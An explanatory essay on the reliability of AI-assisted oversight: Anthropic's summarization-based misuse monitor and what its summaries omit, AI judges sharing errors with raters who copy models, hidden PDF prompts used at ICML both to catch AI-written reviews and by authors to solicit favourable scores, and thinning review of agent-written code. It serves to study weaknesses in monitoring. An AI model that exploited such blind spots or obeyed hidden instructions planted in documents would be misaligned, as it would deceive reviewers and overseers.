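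Claude also writes summaries for Anthropic's investigators. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how the company monitors a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. They wanted to detect harms that no single interaction reveals. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website, but thousands of such requests may come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

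Claude first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), covering the user's intention, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used. It then combines many of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on how that user uses the feature. The report describes possible harms, assigns a harm category, and cites examples that a person can check. Anthropic uses the category to decide which users its staff should review.

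A reviewer first reads the report. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they read the prompts it cites and a random sample of the user's other prompts. Anthropic warns or bans the user if the reviewer confirms a violation.

The system can catch things that ordinary classifiers miss. It revealed patterns such as click farms, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives even though its instructions had not specifically described them. Another Anthropic system, Clio, summarises conversations from many users and groups similar ones to show broad patterns. Sumers and colleagues thought that having people review traffic no classifier had flagged would be impractical and raise privacy concerns. Without a model's summary, some harms may therefore get no review at all.

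### What a summary leaves out

An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If Claude summarizes 200,000 tokens in 400, most of what it omits will not matter to the investigation. But if it omits the one request that shows what the user is planning, the reviewer cannot find it by reading the summary more carefully.

Reviewers can correct a false statement in a summary more easily than an omission. If a summary wrongly claims that a user tried to buy explosives, the reviewer can open the cited conversation and see that it didn't happen, but if the user did try and the summary omits it, the reviewer sees a harmless report and has no reason to open the conversation. Review that starts with a summary is therefore much better at preventing wrongful bans than at catching omitted harms, just as moderators are better at preventing wrongful removals than at catching harmful posts the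 model didn't select.

The random sample of prompts helps only a little with omissions. Reviewers take it only after they suspect a violation, and it may miss the important prompt. If one of a user's 300 prompts is harmful, a sample of ten has about a 3% chance of including it.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of individual interactions with the original prompts and responses, which came from real users and from internal tests in which staff deliberately attempted misuse. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether a use was harmful, and 98% complete enough, though summaries that met these standards could still have minor deficiencies.

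The 98% completeness rate is encouraging, but it is an average over a varied sample, and the rate for harmful interactions could be lower. If ten of 1,000 interactions were harmful and 20 summaries omitted something important, the overall rate would be 98% even if the summaries of all ten harmful interactions were among those 20. That extreme is unlikely in Anthropic's test, because the sample included deliberate attempts at misuse. But Sumers and colleagues do not give a separate rate for harmful interactions, which an analyst would need to estimate missed attacks.

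The test also covered only the first stage. A harmful detail that appears in the summary of one interaction can still disappear when Claude combines hundreds of summaries into a report. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of these combined reports is harder to measure. They found the reports very reliable in practice, but reviewers normally opened the original interactions only when they agreed that a report looked suspicious. This procedure would expose exaggerated reports far more often than reports that made harmful behaviour look innocent.

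#### Models that omit dangers outside their task

A model may also leave something out because its instructions direct its attention elsewhere. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule (a small growth that a doctor might want assessed) and an unrelated, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin gave four models the same cases with different instructions.

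| Model | Reported the danger when asked for all significant findings | Reported it when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule | Reported it when told to mention only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

All four models were able to report the danger, so inability does not explain the omissions. The omissions are unsurprising when a model was told to mention only the nodule. They are more worrying under the middle instruction, because a doctor who asks for a detailed assessment of a nodule would still want to know about a collapsed lung. Across the four, the models completed the nodule assessment in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well on a test of that task alone.

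Shin also tested more capable models on 24 of the cases. GPT-5 never reported the danger in its usable responses under either narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. The problem is therefore not inevitable, but using a more capable model does not guarantee a solution, so a company would have to test the particular model and instructions it uses.

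Shorter answers seemed more likely to omit the danger. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the danger. Answers to an open request averaged 1,770 characters and always mentioned it. However, the OpenAI models continued to omit the danger even as Shin added questions and their answers grew longer. A misuse summary has to be short, which could increase the risk of omission.

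The results may not apply directly to misuse monitoring. Shin used artificial cases, mostly in radiology, and language models judged most of the answers. In a parallel set of driving cases, where the dangers were more obvious, the models omitted fewer of them. Anthropic's summariser also has broader instructions than Shin's models did. Sumers and colleagues told it to flag plainly harmful behaviour even if the behaviour did not match a listed harm, and the explosives example suggests that this can work. A company that asked its summariser only whether a user was committing fraud would have more reason to worry about omissions.

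The person who reads a model's summary may miss the same things the model does. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether a patient had melanoma. If a company gives its model and its reviewers the same narrow question, both may overlook the same unexpected danger, even when the reviewers have the full conversation.

Shin proposes having a second model compare the original material with the first model's report and look for omissions. In 24 cases, GPT-4o mini reported none of the dangerous findings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the second model, recovered all of them. It also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases that contained no such danger. At that rate, a company checking a million harmless summaries would get about 125,000 false alerts. The two models came from different developers, so the result does not show that a model would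 be equally good at finding its own omissions.

### Whether moderators correct a wrong label

When moderators do see a post, a suggested label could still mislead them. Researchers could test this as they did with mammogram readers, by having moderators judge the same posts without labels and with labels that are sometimes wrong.

*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports an experiment modeled on Community Notes, a system in which ordinary users write notes on other people's posts. Participants wrote a note, received supportive, neutral or argumentative feedback, and could then revise the note. The researchers told some participants that the feedback came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. In a second experiment with 1,354 people, raters compared the quality of the notes before and after revision.

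The researchers concluded that AI feedback can improve notes by standing in for people with different political views. Participants had written something before they saw the feedback, so they could compare it with their own judgement, which a moderator who sees a suggested label before reading the post cannot do. The experiment varied the tone and apparent source of the feedback rather than whether it was right, so it cannot show how often moderators err when the advice they receive is wrong.

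The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared right and wrong advice, but its results should not go into a risk estimate for moderation. A moderator can often check a plainly threatening post in seconds, while a post in coded slang may be as hard to judge as a mammogram. The effect of wrong advice probably varies a good deal between kinds of content, and a platform would have to measure it for each.

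### When moderators' decisions train and test the classifier

A classifier's influence on moderators does lasting damage if their decisions become its training data. Meta says it uses every decision by its reviewers to train its technology. This works well for correcting errors when the reviewers judge independently. If they tend to accept the classifier's flags, the next version is trained on the previous version's mistakes as though people had independently confirmed them.

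The table uses the earlier example of a classifier that flags 900 violating posts and 600 innocent ones. It compares moderators who judge every flagged post themselves with moderators who accept half the flags without checking and judge the other half as the first group does.

| | Judge every post | Accept half the flags unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts confirmed | 855 | 878 |
| Innocent posts wrongly confirmed | 60 | 330 |
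| Share of flags that moderators confirm | 61% | 80.5% |
| Share of flags that are actually correct | 60% | 60% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but a company that measured the classifier's precision by how often moderators agreed with it would think precision had risen by about 20 percentage points. The training data would also get worse, because the share of innocent posts among those that moderators labelled as violating would rise from 7% to 27%. Paid raters who use AI without saying so could contaminate a company's labels in a similar way.

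Moderators do not label the 100 violating posts that the classifier never flagged, so the next version cannot learn from them. If the company treats unflagged posts as examples of harmless content, it trains the next version to make the same mistakes. User reports can supply some of the missing examples if a person reviews them.

A similar loop can affect tests of a misuse monitor. Sumers and colleagues compared the harm categories in Claude's reports with the judgements of reviewers who had read those reports, and then adjusted Claude's instructions to improve the match. If a report made a harmful user look innocent, the reviewer might have judged the user innocent too, and the report would then be counted as correct. Reviewers would avoid this by reading some original conversations before any summary.

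Meta tests new AI systems against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers, and says it deploys them only once they consistently outperform its existing methods. That is a sounder test, as long as those reviewers have not seen the AI's answer. Meta reported that one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If results like these hold up, replacing a weak classifier could prevent more harm than adding moderators to review what it selects.

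Some Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that "skeleton teams" remain to deal with the errors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta responded that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose people find 800 of 1,000 violating posts and AI finds 880. If the AI finds all 800 that people find, removing the people leaves no additional violating posts online. But if the two fail independently, together they would find 976, and removing the people would leave 96 more online. The averages are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one is true. Meta itself said in 2024 that people tend to make better decisions than technology on nuanced and novel content, which suggests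 that the AI would miss some posts that people find.

#### Using a model to count the missed posts

Even prevalence can become unreliable if the model that measures it shares the classifier's errors. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It samples content in proportion to known probabilities, including content that the enforcement models did not flag, and a language model labels the sample. If the true prevalence is θ, the model recognises a share r of violating content and wrongly labels a share f of innocent content, the measured prevalence is

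rθ + f(1 − θ)

For rare violations, false alarms matter most. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model recognises 90% of it but wrongly labels 0.1% of everything else as violating, the measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true value. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this by estimating the recognition rate r and the false-alarm rate f, then solving for the true prevalence θ.

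The correction requires the right value of r. The content still on a platform has been through enforcement, so it includes many posts that a model failed to recognise. In the worked example, 145 violating posts remain. A measuring model that recognised 90% of them would count about 131. If it shared the classifier's blind spots, it might recognise only 20 of the 100 posts that the classifier missed and 90% of the other 45, and so count about 61. A company that assumed r was still 90% would then greatly underestimate how many violating posts remained. Dobi and colleagues reduce this risk by checking the model against human judgement and estimating its error rates on subsamples drawn in the same way as the main sample.

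Meta plans to use AI for this measurement as well. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, Meta said its next reports would reflect the change, but it did not say whether the models that measure prevalence are related to those that enforce the rules. In the next enforcement report, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%.

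Better enforcement may explain that fall, but a change in measurement could produce one as large. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of the same kind of content had earlier risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. Meta could separate the two explanations for Facebook by having people label samples from before and after the change without seeing any model's answer.

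## Raters and peer reviewers who use AI without saying so

Meta knows that its moderators see what a model has selected, so it can allow for the dependency when it estimates risk. An organisation can't do that if it pays people for their own judgement and some of them ask a chatbot without telling anyone. It will treat a safeguard as human when it is partly a language model. The damage is greatest when people's answers are the standard for testing an AI system, because the standard then contains a model's mistakes.

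### The 2023 estimate

Researchers and AI developers often hire people through crowdsourcing platforms, websites where workers do short tasks for small payments. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how many of these workers used language models. Around 1 June 2023 they paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar for each medical abstract they condensed to about 100 words. The task came from an earlier study of how people lose information when they summarise text, which cannot be studied using AI-written summaries.

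The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written for the earlier study. It was right 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen in training. Of 46 new summaries, it labelled 21 (46%) as AI-written when the researchers required a probability of at least 50%, and 15 (33%) when they required 98%. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from these two results.

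The workers' keystroke records supported the classifier's labels. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled ten as AI-written. But 46 summaries is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from 20% to 45%. The researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a language model, and they warned that the result might not apply to other tasks.

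### Newer estimates for paid workers

Later estimates depend heavily on the platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. They flagged participants who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 83.7% of 49 participants on MTurk and 8% of 50 on Prolific.

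Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers AI had written, and they could have mistakenly flagged people who drafted answers in another program. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been running many accounts. Still, the survey showed that asking people whether they used AI is not enough. None of the 150 Prolific participants across three versions of the survey admitted using it, including those whose copying and pasting suggested they had.

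Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues observed AI use more directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched conversations to the studies each person was doing at the time. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of these submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one.

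This is the best evidence on Prolific, but it has biases in both directions. Weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than other workers do, which would make the estimate too high. But about three-quarters of these users also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers could not see those conversations. The 1% is also an average across more than 127,000 studies, so the rate could be much higher for a task like summarising medical abstracts.

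Just over half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check because it covers only free text. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and visible instructions banning AI, so workers had little financial reason to stop using it.

Researchers disagree about how many survey responses come from AI agents, programs that fill in a survey with no person involved. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint covering 5,200 respondents, found agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. The cases it detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6% to 41% of participants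 failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Andrew Gordon, who worked on the first preprint, is employed by the survey platform Prolific, according to a disclosure in a letter he co-wrote (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026). His employment is a reason to treat that preprint's lower figures with caution, though the different tests could also explain the gap.

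All these figures come from research platforms. They do not measure AI use by the contractors who label data for AI developers, so a developer would have to investigate its own workforce.

### AI-written peer reviews

Scientific conferences ask several researchers to check each paper separately, and an area chair uses their reviews to recommend a decision. In November 2025, authors who had submitted papers to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, complained that some reviews seemed to come from chatbots. Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, then screened 75,800 of the reviews and flagged 21% as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). More than half showed some sign of AI use, according to Slashdot's summary.

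*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this industry analysis was not peer reviewed. The main worry is that a detector might mistake a human-written review polished with AI for one written by AI. Saha and colleagues, in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), found that Pangram made this mistake on about 3% of polished reviews. If that rate held at ICLR and every review not written by AI had been polished with it, about 19% of the reviews would still be entirely AI-written, so polishing would explain little of the 21%.

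Other detectors are much less reliable. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how much reviews of the same paper repeat each other, found that a detector called MELD flagged 39.5% of polished reviews. Even a 3% error rate is too high for automatic punishment, because it would produce hundreds of false accusations at a conference of this size.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so Pangram's 21% may include some reviews that followed the rules. In response to the complaints, ICLR (2025) said it would use detectors only to flag reviews for people to examine. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected.

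In its later retrospective, ICLR said it had run two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs considered this along with other signs of low quality. ICLR did not publish the share of reviews that both detectors flagged. It chose not to penalise reviewers automatically because the detectors were unreliable and a reviewer who used AI for the writing might still have made sound judgements.

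ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, had a stricter rule for some reviewers and a more certain way to catch those who broke it. It assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Authors could insist on reviewers who were under the ban, but only if they were willing to follow it when they reviewed.

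The organisers then hid instructions in the PDF of every paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instructions told a language model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. They calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the method would wrongly flag even one of the reviews written under the ban. People also inspected every flagged review.

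The method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, and ICML removed them from the reviewer pool.

The 1% is a minimum and can't be compared with Pangram's 21%. The count excludes reviewers who had permission to use AI, but the total includes their reviews. The trap also caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and left the two phrases in their review. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. But word of the method spread early in the review period, and reviewers could easily remove the instructions. Sara Atito, quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI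 peer reviews*, called such prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

Authors can use the same trick to their own advantage. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that some papers at ICML 2025 contained hidden prompts asking language models for favourable scores. If three reviewers give such a paper to a chatbot, one hidden prompt can influence all three reviews. The area chair would see this common-cause failure as agreement among three experts.

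Papers with more than one AI-written review may not be rare. According to *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), papers at these conferences typically receive three or four reviews. If 21% of reviews are AI-written and these are spread at random, about one in five papers with four reviews has at least two AI-written ones. *Twice-Told Critiques* found that reviews of the same paper overlap more than they used to. However, the overlap also rose between reviews that its detector had not flagged, and the study does not establish that AI caused the change. Reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed, or something else may have made their reviews more alike.

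### How copied answers distort the test of an automated judge

AI developers increasingly use one model to score another's answers, because people are too slow and expensive to read them all. They usually check this automated judge by comparing a sample of its verdicts with those of human raters. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, had six people and an automated judge label 90 model responses, with two people labelling each response. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Nothing suggests that these six people used AI, but if raters do copy a model, the comparison partly measures how well one model agrees with another.

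Suppose an AI judge labels answers as harmful or not and is wrong on 10% of them. Human raters are also wrong on 10%, independently of the judge. The two agree when both are right (81% of answers) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree 82% of the time.

Now suppose half the raters copy their answers from the judge's model, which errs on 10% of items. They agree with the judge on every item, while the other half still agree with it 82% of the time. Overall agreement rises to 91%, even though the judge is no better. The table also includes a case in which the same raters instead copy from another company's model, which also errs on 10% of items and shares half of the judge's errors.

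| What half the raters do | Raters' accuracy | Agreement with the judge | Judge's errors that the raters miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge for themselves, like the rest | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| Copy another company's model | 90% | 86% | 30% |
| Copy the judge's own model | 90% | 91% | 55% |

The raters are 90% accurate in every row, so a developer who tested them on questions with known answers would notice nothing wrong. But they catch 90 of the judge's 100 errors in the top row and only 45 in the bottom row, where their conditional failure probability is 55% and the dependence factor is 5.5.

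Comparing the raters with each other does not reveal the problem either. If two randomly chosen raters label each answer and half of all raters copy the judge's model, the raters agree with each other 86.5% of the time, up from 82%. The developer would see more consistent raters and a judge that agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for replacing human raters with a model, recommends always reporting how much the raters agree. This helps to expose careless raters, who tend to disagree, but not raters who copy the same model, who agree very well.

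If the developer knows how accurate the raters are, unexpectedly high agreement with the judge can be a warning sign. Raters who err on 10% of items would agree with a perfect judge only 90% of the time, so 91% agreement is suspiciously high. The 86% agreement in the middle row would not look suspicious.

#### How much contamination to expect

The distortion grows with the share of answers that raters copy. If they copy the judge's model on 1% of items, in line with the average on Prolific, agreement barely rises, from 82% to about 82.2%. If they copy it on 84% of items, roughly the share of participants that Xu and Malkin flagged on MTurk, agreement rises to about 97%.

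Some sets of ratings can still be unsafe when the average is 1%. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Validation studies often use only a few raters, so most would have no heavy AI user, but a study that happened to include one could have a serious problem. If one of six raters copied the judge's model on every rating, agreement in the example would be 85%.

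#### Detecting copied ratings

Software that detects AI writing can't help when a rater's answer is only "harmful" or "harmless". In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose looking for agreement between raters that a model's answers wouldn't explain. The developer has a model label the items and groups them by its label. Within each group, the developer checks whether a rater agrees with other raters more often on the same item than on different items.

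A rater who copies the model calls every answer harmful that the model calls harmful. Among those answers, the copier's labels match another rater's about as often whether the developer compares labels on the same answer or on different ones, so the copier scores about zero. Careful raters tend to call the same few answers harmless, including those where the model is wrong, so they earn a positive score for the information they add to the model's.

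Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of subjective ratings with simulated cheats, and it was more robust than the alternatives they tried. But it works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheats. If the cheats used a different model, they may still agree with each other in ways that the developer's labels do not explain, and so look like careful raters. People who combine their own judgement with a model's answer are also harder to detect than those who copy it.

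### When the reviewer uses another company's model

A rater at one company may well consult another company's chatbot. This would do little harm if different companies' models made unrelated mistakes, because a model that erred as often as a careful rater and independently of the judge would catch just as many of the judge's errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each model picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

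Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, and don't show how often that happens. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and two people would probably agree on them more often than chance too. Part of the correlation may therefore come from questions that are hard for everyone rather than from similar training.

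Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for how accurate each model is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. The result is 0 when two models agree no more than independent ones would. More capable models tended to be more similar.

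Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). The bias extended to models outside a judge's own family, so choosing a judge from another company would not remove it.

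#### Later measurements of shared errors

Two studies from 2026 measured the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two judges always fail together. If the judge and the copied model have the same error rate p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, a rater who copies the model misses this share of the judge's errors:

ρ + (1 − ρ)p

This is Yang and Park's version of the THERP formulas, which uses the correlation instead of the share a. The last column of the table applies it to a judge and a copied model that each err on 10% of items.

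| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors | Judge's errors that a copying rater misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family, *SynthAVE* (2026) | 0.53 | 58% |
| Different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 41% |
| Two Gemini models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 0.40 | 46% |
| Leading models from different companies, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.42 | 48% |
| A leading model and an open-weight one, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.07 | 16% |

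*SynthAVE* used 21 judges to check labels for products sold online and found that changing the model family helped somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared judges on a standard test of choosing the better of two answers and found that changing the company made no difference among the leading models. In both papers, a rater who copied another company's leading model would miss four or five times as many of the judge's errors as a careful rater who misses 10%.

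Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shared few errors with the leading ones. They were also less accurate, so the 16% is optimistic. If the model the rater copied was wrong on 20% of items, the rater would miss about 28% of the judge's errors and dispute more of its correct verdicts. A weaker model can therefore be a better check on a strong judge than another strong model, though it raises more false alarms.

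Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, and their majority vote did not meaningfully beat the best single judge. *SynthAVE*'s 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Even so, at least one model was right on 98.4%.

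Individual pairs of models can differ widely from these averages. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. For four example pairs on difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. A company that suspects its raters of using a particular chatbot should therefore test that chatbot on the items its own judge got wrong, using correct answers established without either model.

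## Engineers approving AI-written code and agents' actions

Conferences and survey platforms struggle to find out who used a chatbot, but software companies can tell more easily because their engineers use AI openly and their systems record who or what wrote, reviewed and approved each change. At one company with unusually detailed records, people review a shrinking share of a fast-growing amount of code, though it is much harder to tell how many mistakes get through review.

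### One change, step by step

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands. Suppose an engineer asks one to add a way for customers to download their invoices from a website. The agent writes the code, some tests and a description, and submits them as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before the company merges it into its shared code. A second model reviews the pull request, and an engineer approves it.

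The code has a serious flaw that lets a customer download someone else's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. The tests pass because they check only that customers can download their own invoices. The description calls the feature secure, and the second model finds no problems.

| Step | What the approver sees | What no model produced |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes the request | The request, if someone linked it to the change | All of it |
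| A model writes the code | The new lines beside the old ones | The old lines, if people wrote them |
| The model writes tests | A pass or fail for each test | The result, but not the choice of what to test |
| The model writes a description | A summary of the change | Nothing |
| A second model reviews the change | Its comments, if any | Nothing, unless it passes on the output of an ordinary program |

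The approver can see the flawed code, unlike a misuse investigator whose summary leaves out the dangerous request, so approving it would be an omission error, not a result of filtering. But the passing tests, the description and the clean review all suggest that the code is safe, and they all depend on a model's predictions of what could go wrong. The tests are the most persuasive because they involve running the code. But Ghanem points out that tests from the same source as the code confirm that the program does what the model expected, which may not be what users need.

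The engineer's request is independent evidence, but it may be vague. Ghanem cites a preprint by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program. Many versions failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. An approver who knows that customers must not see each other's invoices could catch the flaw even if the request omitted that rule. They could also open the website and try another customer's invoice number, which would give them evidence not selected by any model.

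Engineers seem to check an agent's tests less often than its other work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 41% of their changes that reorganised code and 25% of their bug fixes. For each type of human-written change, the share was between 8% and 14%. Most projects rarely skip review. A bad test does no direct harm to users, but reviewers can keep relying on it for every later change to the same code.

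### How review has coped with more code

According to Anthropic, coding agents now work on more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. The true share is probably higher, because engineers can use AI without leaving a trace.

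At one mid-sized business-software company, the share reached about 90%. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

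| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Applying the table's percentages to that growth implies that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers commented on more pull requests than before but on a smaller share of the total. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

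Reviewers did not seem more lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five coding agents attracted more comments than human ones, although they merged faster. The company's reviewers seem to have been overloaded, which leaves less attention for both AI-written and human-written changes.

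Other evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits* found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI and typically a smaller share of those with them, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from developers who did not own the code they were changing went through faster than those from core members, while non-owners' pull requests made without AI took longer.

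### Why flat revert rates do not show that review works

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as AI use grew. Together with the fairly steady merge rate, the researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable. But neither figure measures how well people review. Reviewers who lower their standards will keep the merge rate up, and a revert happens only if someone notices the defect after the merge:

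reverts = defective changes × share that review misses × share that someone later notices and reverts

The invented figures below, per 1,000 pull requests, show two ways review could get twice as bad without changing the number of reverts.

| | Before AI | With AI, fewer defects noticed later | With AI, fewer defects written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Share that review misses | 40% | 80% | 80% |
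| Defects merged | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Share later noticed and reverted | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Reverts | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, twice as many defects reach users, but engineers notice a smaller share of them because they no longer read much of the code. They might also repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. In the last column, the model writes better code, so users are no worse off for now. But the company has lost much of its protection against a future model that writes worse code.

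He and colleagues add that reverts become a smaller share of the total as volume grows, and that engineers may have used AI for safer changes. They also found that engineers did not tend to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change, but they only counted fixes that the same engineer opened within 14 days. The invoice flaw might go unnoticed for longer than that, until a customer exploits it.

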